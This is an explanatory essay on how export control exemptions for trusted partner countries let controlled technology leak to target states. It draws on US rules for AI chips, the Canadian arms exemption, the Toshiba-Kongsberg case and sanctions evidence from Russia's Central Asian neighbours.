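# Leakage through trusted-partner exemptions in technology control regimes

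## How control regimes treat trusted partners

An export control is a law that lets a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory and who abroad may have them. Modern controls cover weapons and dual-use items, which are commercial products that also have military uses, such as computers, radars and machine tools. The government publishes a list that describes each controlled item by its technical characteristics. To export a listed item, a firm applies for a licence for that particular export, and officials grant or refuse it after reviewing the buyer and the stated use. The aim is to keep the technology away from one or more target countries. During the Cold War these were the Soviet Union, its allies and China. The main target of today's American controls on AI chips is China.

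Most regimes exempt some buyers from this procedure. An exemption is a rule that lets controlled items go to certain countries or firms without a licence; US dual-use law calls it a license exception. The countries and firms that benefit are trusted partners, which the exporting government judges unlikely to pass the items on. The usual arguments for exemptions are practical. In comments printed in GAO's *Export Controls* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the Commerce Department argued that lighter rules for allies help their forces work together, remove a reason for foreign firms to avoid American parts, and free officials to concentrate on riskier buyers.

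The drawback of exempting trusted partners is leakage, which occurs when controlled technology reaches a target country or is used there despite the control, whether or not anyone broke a law.

### Licences, end users and re-exports

Every licence application refers to an end user, the person or organisation that will finally use the item, and an end use, what they will do with it. A precision machine tool may be harmless in a factory that makes car gearboxes and dangerous in one that makes missile parts. Officials therefore try to establish which factory it is going to and whether the buyer is telling the truth. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, listed the main considerations as the item's technical specifications, the proposed end use and end user, and whether the target country could get the same thing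 elsewhere. In the United States, the Commerce Department receives applications for dual-use items, and the Departments of Defense and Energy help review them.

Export control paperwork is meant to prevent diversion, the sending of an item to a user or place other than the one the exporter declared or the government authorised. In some cases the buyer signs a statement of end use. In others the buyer's government issues an import certificate and takes responsibility for stopping the goods from going further.

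American rules of the 1980s applied not only to shipped goods but also to technical data, which counted as exported when a foreign engineer inspected American equipment or was told in conversation how it worked, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987).

Governments have never agreed on who should control re-export, the shipping of a controlled item from the country that first received it to another country. The United States claims authority over American goods wherever they are, so a French firm that wants to resell an American computer abroad needs Washington's approval if a direct sale from the United States to the new destination would have needed a licence. The National Academies panel found that Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany all objected to this claim. None controlled its own dual-use goods this way,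 and three had passed laws to protect their sovereignty against the American control. All five preferred to rely on the importing government. Under that approach, the exporting country's control ends at the partner's border, and control of any re-export then depends on the partner's laws and how strictly it enforces them.

### The regimes

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, was the West's export control system during the Cold War. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg started it in January 1950, after a November 1949 agreement that may never have been written down. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. By 1987 the members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. COCOM kept separate lists for munitions, atomic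 energy and industrial goods with military potential, and members had to agree unanimously to add an item to any list.

COCOM's control over a sale to a target country depended on the item. Every member had to consent to sales of the most sophisticated goods. For less sophisticated goods, a government only had to notify the committee 30 days before shipment, and for the least sophisticated, it approved the sale itself and submitted monthly statistics. Exports to neutral countries needed a national licence but no committee vote. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* stresses that COCOM was not based on a treaty or an executive agreement, had no enforcement power, and could not legally bind its members to its decisions. The members dissolved it in March 1994.

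The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM, began work in 1996. Its 42 members include India, which joined in 2017, and Russia, which COCOM had existed to restrain. China is not a member. The members agree by consensus on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies to control, and each government then decides its own export licences. Members tell one another about certain sales and refusals, but none can veto another's export.

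The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers trade in nuclear material, reactors and the equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. A second list covers dual-use items that could help make a bomb. The main supplier states formed the group after India's 1974 nuclear test. It now has 48 member governments, including Russia and, since 2004, China. Its guidelines change only by consensus, and here too each government makes its own licensing decisions.

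The US government runs its dual-use export controls alone and can change them without asking its partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 law, while the State Department handles weapons separately. BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important group for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS also claims authority over certain goods made entirely abroad if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. This claim covers nearly all advanced chips.

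### Four kinds of exemption

A government that wants to exempt its partners from licensing has to decide whom or what to trust. American law has an example of each main option.

The simplest exemptions are based on the destination country. Under the Strategic Trade Authorization, which BIS introduced in 2011, exporters may ship many kinds of dual-use items without a licence to listed low-risk countries. GAO counted 36 such countries in 2012, and eight more for a narrower range of goods. The exporter checks that the item and the country qualify, obtains a statement from the recipient and files the shipping data. In the first twelve months, 74 exporters used the exemption for 604 transactions worth $33.9 million. The State Department's much older exemption for Canada covered about 35,000 transactions in the year to September 2008. A destination exemption covers everyone in the country who is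 not on a blacklist, so the exporting government relies on the partner state to know what its own firms are doing.

A control regime can instead trust an approved firm. BIS examines a foreign company once and approves it as a validated end user, and suppliers may then ship agreed items to it without individual licences. The National Academies describe a similar Commerce Department proposal from 1986 to certify reliable foreign firms inside COCOM countries. Those firms could then pass the goods only to other certified firms. Unlike that proposal, the validated end-user programme can cover a company in a country whose government gets no exemption, and its first approvals, in 2007, were for plants in China. BIS opened the programme to data centres in October 2024. It can also take the status away, as it did in its rules of December 2024.

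A regime can also look at the country of the buyer's parent company. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence when a Malaysian-owned one next door cannot. BIS also uses the parent's country to restrict exports, requiring a licence under a headquarters rule for any buyer whose ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau, even if the buyer itself is in London or Tokyo.

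The last kind of exemption depends on the partner's own law. Under License Exception Implemented Export Controls, which BIS created in September 2024 for items such as quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, an item needs no US licence if the destination country has adopted an equivalent control on it. BIS keeps a table of the countries eligible for each item, and a country can qualify for one item but not another. Congress tried something similar in 1985, when it offered the easier licensing terms of COCOM members to outside countries that agreed to comparable restrictions. This kind of exemption gives other governments a reason to legislate, which a destination-based exemption does not do once a country is on the list. However, eligibility depends on the partner's rules, and two governments with the same rule may enforce it very differently.

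### The country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, combined all of these ideas in the fullest attempt to rank countries for AI chips. BIS announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The Washington think tank CSIS suggested in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that it might be the most ambitious piece of technological statecraft in modern history. BIS already required licences for advanced chips going to China and dozens of other countries. The rule extended the requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it by country in three tiers.

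Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Chips could go to them without a licence and in any quantity. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that a company in one of these countries did not count as Tier 1 if its ultimate parent was headquartered outside Tier 1. The German subsidiary of a Chinese or Emirati company therefore did not qualify.

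Tier 3 was Country Group D:5 and Macau, where BIS presumed it would refuse applications. All other countries outside Tier 1 were in Tier 2, which surprised many people by including Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union. Gibson Dunn attributes this to BIS judging countries by their export controls rather than their friendship with the United States. The Tier 2 governments had not yet adopted controls on chips and computing power like those of the United States and the Tier 1 countries.

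BIS set quantity limits for Tier 2 countries in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Each Tier 2 company could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Larger orders needed a licence. BIS presumed approval until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 such chips, and presumed refusal after that.

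Data centre companies could get round the national ceiling by becoming validated end users. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out two versions of this status. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply for a universal authorisation to build almost anywhere if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in Tier 1 countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Companies from Tier 2 could apply for national authorisations, each covering one country and with its own cap. BIS set these caps so that the resulting clusters would stay about a year behind the size it thought necessary for training the most advanced models. Applicants had to satisfy BIS on ownership, cybersecurity, supply chain and staff. The rule also controlled model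 weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

Exporters were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported a week earlier that the Trump administration intended to replace the rule with a simpler one, and that month BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it. The rule remained in the regulations until a November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, in which BIS states that it "has never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the exemption for chips that go abroad for development or manufacture and its worldwide claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips. It also brought back the narrower licence requirements by country group that the tiers had replaced. Because the tiers were never enforced, there is no direct evidence of whether they would have reduced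 leakage, but they show how BIS graded its partners when it had to rank all of them.

### Routes of leakage

Technology that goes to a trusted partner can reach a target country by four routes.

- **Looser partner governments:** a partner may apply a shared control less strictly than the others do and approve a sale to the target country that they would have refused.
- **Re-export:** a buyer in a partner country may receive an item without a licence and send it on, often by transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country on the way to their real destination.
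- **Subsidiaries:** a company from the target country may buy through a foreign subsidiary that looks like a local firm, which is how, by Gibson Dunn's account of BIS's reasoning, Chinese companies got round the earlier chip controls.
- **Remote access:** a customer in the target country may rent computing power from a data centre somewhere else, so that the chips never move, an arrangement that BIS (2026) set out to restrict with the November 2026 rule.

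## What an exemption removes and why leaks follow

When a government exempts a trusted partner from licensing, its export law still applies to the goods. An exporter who knowingly sends an exempt item to a forbidden buyer still commits an offence. The exemption changes who examines a sale, and whether anyone does so before the goods leave.

### The checks that disappear

GAO's 2012 comparison of licensed and exempt American exports divides the agencies' work into ten activities. Seven promote compliance: reviewing applications, vetting the parties, monitoring end use, analysing shipping data, reviewing exporters' compliance, keeping lists of suspect parties, and training exporters and foreign officials. The other three are border inspection, investigation and punishment. Only application review, vetting and compliance reviews differ between licensed and exempt exports. GAO did not assess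 how well any of the activities work.

An exemption removes application review, so the government often first learns of an exempt sale from the shipping record. Officials also no longer see the sales they would have refused. If an unknown company applies for a licence to buy 400 military cameras, the government learns that somebody wants them, even if it refuses the licence.

Vetting still happens under most exemptions, but later or by someone else. Before approving a licence, officials screen every party against watch lists, past exports, police records and intelligence, and they may visit the buyer. Under the Strategic Trade Authorization, the Commerce Department screens the parties after the goods have shipped. Under the exemption for Canada, the State Department does not screen them, and a Canadian agency, the Controlled Goods Directorate, approves the recipients. State Department officials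 told GAO they trusted the agency because Canada wants to be seen as a reliable trading partner. Under the defence trade treaty with the United Kingdom, in force since 2012, both governments vet a company once, and it can then trade with other approved companies without further review.

Compliance reviews rely on the exporter's own records, and exempt exporters have more paperwork than licensed ones. The Strategic Trade Authorization requires a statement in which the recipient promises not to send the item to a prohibited place or user. Commerce officials told GAO that this statement would help them prove intent if the recipient broke the promise. But it stays in the exporter's files, and it doesn't screen out dishonest buyers, who can sign it too.

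The roughly 35,000 transactions under the Canadian exemption in the year to September 2008 were worth about $1.7 billion, an average of just under $50,000. The State Department had first told Congress the total was $17 billion, and it still had no newer figures when GAO reported in late 2012. Transfers of know-how are even harder to count because exporters file electronic shipping data for hardware but not for technology. As a result, the State Department could not tell whether companies had already sent technology to Britain under the new treaty.

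### The Canadian arms exemption

The best-documented leakage through a partner exemption involved Canada. GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002) traces the exemption to a regulation that took effect in January 1954. The United States and Canada had agreed in 1941 that each would supply the other with the weapons it was best able to make, and a 1956 agreement gave Canadian firms equal consideration for most Pentagon contracts. The exemption covered many unclassified military items. American companies using it had to register with the State Department, determine whether the item qualified, usually obtain a written statement of the permitted use, and tell the recipient not to re-export the item without American approval.

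By 1999 the State Department had a list of 19 criminal investigations and seizures connected with the exemption. Three were completed diversions:

- **Pakistan:** a major American defence company sent components, technical data and manuals to its own plant in Canada. The plant assembled complete communications systems, exported them to Pakistan and trained the Pakistani army to use them. The State Department had already refused to allow such exports because Congress prohibited them.
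- **China:** a Chinese national set up a Canadian company, used the exemption to buy a long-range infrared camera and shipped it to China. The same person then ordered 400 more.
- **Iran:** 58 armoured vehicles, originally sold to the Canadian armed forces, went to Europe without American approval and from there to Iran.

The other 16 cases were attempted diversions or technical breaches. Some were minor, such as when a company sent a Swedish engine to Canada for repair under an exemption that did not cover the job. Others were serious. In one, an Iranian intelligence group tried to buy parts for Hawk anti-aircraft missiles through a company it had set up in Canada. The United States asked for extradition but did not get it.

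Several buyers knew the exemption well. When an American company told a Chinese customer that it could not export infrared equipment to China, the customer suggested selling the equipment to a Canadian company under the exemption and re-exporting it from Canada. A Chinese-owned company in Canada, separate from the one that had already shipped a camera, ordered 400 infrared cameras and told the seller to use the exemption.

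Exporters themselves disclosed 23 further misuses. In a few, they had sent technical manuals or software support that the State Department would probably have refused to license. One disclosure came from a firm that was under investigation for diversions to Iran and that the government had already barred from exporting. The firm came forward only after law enforcement had contacted it.

Exempt shipments faced few checks at the border. Customs officials told GAO that they inspected less than 1% of exports. About 400 of 7,500 inspectors worked on exports, spread over 301 ports, and one port GAO visited had a single export inspector, so nobody checked exports there when that person was off duty. To check a claim to the exemption, an inspector had to look up the exporter's registration and past violations and then read the arms regulations, often with the truck already at the crossing. In its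 reply to GAO, the State Department called Customs "the first and last government agency to review the prospective export". Yet the department gave Customs unreliable advice, saying twice that one company's ammunition powder was exempt and later that it needed a licence.

Prosecutors also had trouble with cases under the exemption. They must show criminal intent, and agents said that these cases usually required undercover operations. In GAO's *Defense Trade* (2005), Justice Department officials attribute the difficulty to the limited paper trail that exempt exports leave. Homeland Security officials told GAO that they generally opposed exemptions because exemptions made it easier to divert items without detection.

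The State Department narrowed the exemption in April 1999 by requiring licences for all firearms and their ammunition, missiles, spacecraft, and every item on the international missile control list. It also wrote into the exemption a duty to obtain documents showing that a Canadian would use the item in Canada and that any re-export would have American approval.

The two governments then spent more than two years negotiating a replacement, mainly because of unauthorised re-exports. Until then Canada had not controlled everything on the American arms list, so radiation-hardened circuits and equipment for designing and testing nuclear weapons, for instance, could leave Canada without a Canadian licence. Canada extended its controls to the whole list, set up a register of people and firms allowed to receive exempt items, and required American consent before anyone re-exported an item or passed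 it to another user in Canada. In return, the United States widened the exemption again from May 2001. It still required licences for missile technology and began requiring them for advanced infrared detectors, the kind of equipment that Chinese buyers had sought through Canada.

GAO's figures show that buyers for China, Iran and Pakistan used the exemption, but not how often, because nobody knows how many diversions went undetected. Customs inspected 1% of shipments, but multiplying the known cases by 100 would be wrong because inspectors do not choose shipments at random and many cases began with tips or undercover work. The list is also skewed towards goods that came back within reach of American officials. In five of the 19 cases, officials seized or intercepted goods passing through the United States on their way from Canada to another country, which goods shipped directly from Halifax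 would have avoided.

The 23 disclosures are also a poor measure of trends. Most came after the 1999 change, which made the rules clearer, so they may reflect more honesty or better understanding rather than more violations. There is no matching count for licensed exports, which smugglers also divert, and GAO notes that some of the enforcement problems apply to both licensed and exempt exports. The 19 cases are therefore a minimum for leakage through Canada, and they do not show how much of it licensing would have prevented.

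### Why leakage follows the weakest partner

A simple model explains why a single lax partner can matter more than several strict ones. Suppose a trader can buy a controlled item in a partner country and sell it for more in the target country. On average the trader gains if

*price premium > transport cost + (chance of detection × loss on detection)*

The loss is everything detection costs the trader, including the goods, the missed sale and any fine. If the premium is $60,000, transport costs $10,000 and the loss is $100,000, the trader breaks even at a 50% chance of detection.

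Now suppose that five partner countries have the same exemption. Four of them detect 60% of diversions and the fifth detects 10%. Diversion through a strict partner loses $10,000 per item and diversion through the lax one earns $40,000, so traders will use the lax one. An official who looked only at the average detection rate, which is 50%, would wrongly conclude that diversion does not pay. The table gives the trader's average gain in thousands of dollars, first for this example and then after a change to one of its numbers.

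| Situation | Average detection | Gain through a strict partner | Gain through the lax partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | −10 | 40 |
| Strict partners detect 90% | 74% | −40 | 40 |
| Lax partner detects 55% | 59% | −10 | −5 |
| Premium rises to 75 | 50% | 5 | 55 |

Better enforcement in the four strict countries raises the average a great deal but leaves the profitable route open, while a smaller rise in the average, all of it in the lax country, closes it. As the last row shows, successful controls can make the item scarcer in the target country, which raises the premium and makes even the strict partners profitable to use. Heavier penalties would help everywhere, but deterring traders who face a 10% chance of detection would take a loss of more than $500,000, five times the figure in the example.

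An exemption tends to lower the chance of detection, because nobody reviews the sale beforehand. It can also let traders choose which country to divert goods from. The Strategic Trade Authorization, for example, covers re-exports between eligible countries as well as exports from the United States, so an item can move without a licence from a strict partner to a laxer one before it is diverted.

The model leaves out three complications. Traders do not know their exact chance of being caught. Detection should rise as traffic moves to a small country, because a sudden import of thousands of specialised machines will attract attention. Transport costs can be large for an armoured vehicle and trivial for a box of AI chips. These complications limit how much a weak route can carry, but the strict partners' efforts still do not replace checks on the lax one.

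### Evidence from sanctions

Export control agencies publish too little data to test the model directly. Economic sanctions are a useful substitute because customs statistics record much of the trade that replaces what the sanctions cut off. Evidence from sanctions can help show whether a government's allies reliably refrain from trading with its targets and whether goods move to the routes with the fewest checks.

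*Trading with Sanctioned States* (Early 2009) studies the behaviour of allies in 76 sanctions episodes between 1950 and 1990. For each year of each episode, Early checked whether each other country in the world had become a "sanctions-buster", meaning that it accounted for at least 5% of the target's trade and that its trade with the target was growing at least five percentage points faster than before the sanctions. Countries met this test in 1,495 of 63,778 cases, or 2.3%.

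Early found that a defence pact with the sanctioning state multiplied a country's odds of sanctions-busting by 1.39. If politics governed such trade, allies should have been less likely than others to step in. The absolute change is small because sanctions-busting is rare. For a country at the 2.3% average, the probability would rise to about 3.2%. The size of the ally's economy mattered much more, and rivalry with the target made no clear difference.

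Early argues that firms trade where it is profitable, and that their governments mostly let them. For example, the United Arab Emirates signed a defence pact with the United States in 1994, while Iran was occupying islands the UAE claimed, and still became the best-known source of sanctions-busting trade with Iran. Early refined this view in *Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States* (2012), which argues that allies cooperate when they have little to lose, and use the alliance as cover when the trade is valuable.

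Golub's *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting* (2020) disputed part of this. Countries that are friendly with the United States may trade more with many places, sanctions or not, so Golub compared trade between the same two countries in years with and without American sanctions, using data from 1950 to 2006. He found no effect of an American alliance on sanctions-busting during the Cold War, but he did find one after 1991. For an ally that did 1% of its trade with the target, the alliance was associated with 24.1% more trade in normal years and 41.5% more in sanctions years. When he changed the statistical method, the result held for allies' exports to the target but not for total trade.

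Golub's comparison is the more careful one, so the Cold War half of Early's finding is doubtful. Neither study concerns exemptions directly. Both measured all recorded trade, much of it legal, and the allied governments had often never agreed to the sanctions. But the studies undermine the assumption that an exporting government can tell from a security alliance alone which countries will uphold its restrictions. Early and Peterson (2021) observe in *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* that even among governments with their own sanctions, few invest much in enforcing them.

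The best evidence that goods move to weakly checked routes comes from trade with Russia. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union banned exports to Russia of many goods, from semiconductors to luxury clothing. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan faced no such ban, and they belong to a customs union with Russia in which goods cross borders with few checks. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) uses monthly export figures for thousands of narrow product categories from 2017 to 2022. It compares sanctioned goods with other goods, before and after the ban, and exports to these three countries with exports to the rest of the world. These comparisons rule out explanations such as a general boom in Kazakhstan or a worldwide rise in demand for one product.

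EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 30% relative to other goods, with no difference in trend before the war. The extra trade equalled only about 10% of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, but in more than 200 product categories the share was high. Those categories matter more than the average for a control aimed at a few critical components.

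Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov's 2024 update, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, which uses data to the end of 2023, found that many of the goods had never reached the three countries. Exporters declared Kazakhstan as the destination, for example, and sent the goods overland through Russia, where they stayed. Such goods appear in European export records but not in the import records of the stated destination. They made up about half of the abnormal exports to the three countries in 2022 and 2023.

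Other neutral countries bordering the customs union had much less of this missing trade. Chupilkin and colleagues suggest this is because goods bound for those countries have to leave the union, which creates a record at its border. Rerouting was also weaker for products whose sellers usually rely on bank finance, perhaps because banks check the deals. Both patterns fit the model, since more goods leaked where there were fewer checks. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, abnormal exports began to fall, somewhat faster for dual-use goods than for others. The growing threat of American penalties on middlemen may also have contributed.

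The EU had left Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unsanctioned rather than exempting them as reliable partners, so these results are evidence about routes rather than trust. Trade statistics also cannot trace a particular machine to a Russian factory. Still, new routes appeared within two to four months, whereas the United States and Canada took more than two years to agree on a repair to their exemption. Routes through Central Asia have also lasted. Odessa Journal reports a study by the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a Washington organisation, that found higher flows of priority goods such as transceivers and machine tools from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia in 2025, though it gives no volumes.

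### The case for exempting partners

Exemptions can still be useful because reviewing applications takes staff, and licensing agencies have few. The State Department had 37 positions for arms licensing officers in 2003 and later moved five of them to other work, while processing times rose. If a few dozen people must also review routine sales of vehicle parts to Canada, they have less time to review a new trading company in a riskier country. In the model, exempting strict partners can reduce leakage if the agency uses the time it saves to raise detection at lax ones. Commerce made that argument to GAO in 2012, but an exemption does not by itself ensure that the agency uses the time this way. In 2002 the Customs Service said that it lacked the staff and money to enforce further exemptions for Britain and Australia except by spot checks.

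Exemptions also help allies work together, and withholding one can quickly disrupt that work. In 2001 an exporter planned to bring target aircraft into the United States temporarily for NATO training. The State Department wrongly refused to apply the Canadian exemption, the exporter cancelled, and the remaining exercises were called off. Exemptions also give the United States something to bargain with. Canada rewrote its export laws, registered its recipients and accepted American control over re-exports while negotiating to regain easier access. It probably would not have done so if the United States had offered nothing in return.

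Commerce's remaining argument is that some foreign firms avoid American parts to escape licensing delays, and the United States then loses legal control over where their finished products go. Under an exemption with conditions on re-export, the United States gives up advance review but keeps that control. If enough firms avoid American parts because of licensing, a stricter rule could leave more technology outside American control than an exemption would. The argument is plausible for generic components that many countries make, and weaker for items with no foreign substitute. Commerce gave GAO no figures on how often firms switch.

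## Partners with looser controls: COCOM and Wassenaar

A government that exempts its partners relies on their licensing offices to refuse the sales it would have refused itself. COCOM's members relied on one another in this way for more than forty years. They shared one list of controlled goods, but each government interpreted the list itself and chose how closely to examine an application. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of the 1987 study, American firms that were unsure whether the list covered a product tended to refuse the order or ask for permission, while foreign firms were more likely to fill the order.

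### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known failure of COCOM involved exports that two governments had licensed. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) traces it to John Walker, an American sailor who spied for the Soviet Union. His spy ring warned Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. Smoother propellers are quieter, but cutting them takes a very large computer-controlled milling machine that can move along many axes at once. COCOM banned selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes.

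In early 1980, Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba Corporation subsidiary that made a nine-axis propeller milling machine. Toshiba Machine sold through C. Itoh, the trading house that normally handled its exports, to avoid making Japanese licensing officials suspicious. The Japanese firms turned to Kongsberg Trade, an arm of Norway's state-owned weapons maker, Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, for the computers to run the machines.

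The parties signed five contracts in 1981. In the first, C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport four milling machines with five years of service and spare parts. In the second, Kongsberg Trade sold Tekmashimport a numerical controller, the computer that guides the cutting tool. In the third, Kongsberg Trade agreed to supply controllers to Toshiba Machine, which would fit them before shipment. In the last two, the manufacturers each agreed to pay Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

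Both manufacturers then applied for export licences. They disclosed that the goods were going to Leningrad but lied about what the goods were. The table follows the account in King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

| Goods | Description given to the licensing office | What the Soviet buyers received |
|---|---|---|
| Four Toshiba machines, 1981, $17.4 million | Two-axis machines for a civilian electricity project | Nine-axis machines, two storeys high, able to shape propellers 30 feet across |
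| Kongsberg controllers and software | Spare parts for less advanced machines at a civilian site | Controllers for the nine-axis machines, with software for designing and making propellers |
| Four more Toshiba machines, 1983, $10.7 million | Drilling machines | Five-axis propeller milling machines |

The lie about the axes kept the sale from COCOM review. If the companies had described the machines correctly, Japan would have needed the consent of every other member. A two-axis machine needed approval only from Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). MITI's inspectors did not question the application, although the model listed was not in Toshiba's sales brochures, and no Japanese official noticed that a different machine had left the country. Wrubel cites press reports that a MITI employee had written a memo for Toshiba on how to get around the COCOM rules.

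The authorities had other chances to notice. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install them in a naval shipyard near Leningrad. But Norway had only six officials for all its export licensing and Japan had only 34 inspectors for COCOM cases, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office employed 488 people.

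Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. Japanese officials said that the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money to keep quiet, did not get it, and wrote to COCOM in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had inferred it from a series of clues. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper on 27 April 1987.

Both governments then moved quickly. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London estimates that the ban cost the company more than $100 million in sales, or 12% of its exports. The police arrested two employees. Toshiba Machine's president resigned, as did the chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation, although Wrubel found no evidence that the parent company had known of the sale. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for COCOM violations from three years to five and planned to increase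 its number of inspectors to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg Trade, charged its manager and began reviewing every licence issued to Kongsberg since 1970. It also proposed a law that would give prosecutors ten years instead of two to bring a case, and added three people to its six-person licensing office.

The harm to the US Navy is much less certain than the facts of the sale. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and Japan disputed the American assessment. The Soviet navy was also making its submarines quieter on its own, and the first two Toshiba machines were in place only by December 1983. American officials were unsure which machines cut submarine propellers. They first thought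 the nine-axis machines did, but later decided that it was the five-axis machines and that the larger ones were for aircraft carriers.

Norwegian police findings made the damage even harder to attribute to Toshiba. After a seven-month investigation, the police reported that Kongsberg's controllers had been reaching the Soviet Union since 1974 on about 140 milling machines built by French, British, Italian and West German firms. Kongsberg sold most of the controllers to other European countries, where manufacturers attached them to their own machines and re-exported them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Two systems went to China. Much of the machinery ended up in Soviet military plants, some of which made nuclear arms and submarine propellers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

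The police named Toshiba Machine, three West German firms, and one firm each from France, Italy and Britain as suspected of breaking COCOM rules. These were only suspicions, and Norway published them partly to head off American sanctions, so it had a reason to show that others were involved. Of the countries concerned, only West Germany responded to Norway's requests for cooperation. Officials at Norway's own trade ministry had destroyed many of the documents on the sales.

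Unlike the Toshiba sale, these controllers show a weakness in trade among partners. A controller going from Norway to Italy was an export to an ally. Once an Italian firm had built it into a milling machine, the Norwegian office no longer had a say, and the only remaining check was an Italian official reviewing the specifications of an Italian product.

### Re-export through neutral states

Soviet buyers could also obtain COCOM goods through European countries outside the Cold War alliances. These governments would not publicly join COCOM but cooperated in private. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how the United States withheld strategic materials from Sweden until June 1951, when the Swedish government gave unofficial assurances that it would not let American strategic goods go on to the East. Switzerland orally agreed the same year to limit its own strategic exports.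 In Austria and Finland, committees of American officials screened shipments from the United States.

Import certificates and delivery verifications backed up these promises. The importer asked its own government for an import certificate, usually a pledge that the item would not go on to a target country. The exporter's government asked for this certificate before granting a licence. After the goods arrived, the importing government issued a delivery verification to confirm that the importer had them. Rathkolb (2006), in *Austria*, writes that Austria adopted the system after *Life* magazine called the country a "sieve to the East" in 1953. An Austrian firm could then get an American licence only with a certificate from the trade ministry in Vienna. Austria introduced a similar system in 1985, this time with a basis in law.

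The documents covered the goods only as far as the first importer. A delivery verification proved that a computer had reached Vienna, but not that it was still there a month later. After that, preventing a re-export depended on what the importing country's law allowed its officials to do. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* record visits in early 1986 to Sweden and Austria, where officials were trying to detect more diversions but had limited legal power to stop a re-export. COCOM members asked only a handful of countries outside COCOM for the two documents. Few members checked buyers in person, and few had anything like the American list of people and firms barred from receiving exports.

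Goods in transit were another gap, because a container could sit in a bonded customs zone on its way through a country without being imported. COCOM governments said they would open such shipments if they had evidence of a crime, but most lacked both the staff and the inclination to search without it, and West German law limited what officials could do with goods in transit.

The best-known diversion of the period involved almost all of these gaps. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, had supplied the Soviet Union with electronics since the early 1970s and at one time had more than 75 firms in six Western countries. In 1981 the United States put him on its list of forbidden customers. Time reported that over the next two years he still used a company he controlled to buy two VAX minicomputers from the West German subsidiary of their American maker, Digital Equipment Corporation.

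In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers that his front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought in the United States. Some of the equipment had apparently gone to South Africa first, according to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983). By November part of it was on a Swedish container ship that was due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours. American officials alerted West Germany a day before the ship docked. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that a judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, but three appeal judges reversed the decision while the ship was still in port. In *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983), the US Treasury Secretary thanked the West German finance minister for the 9 November seizure.

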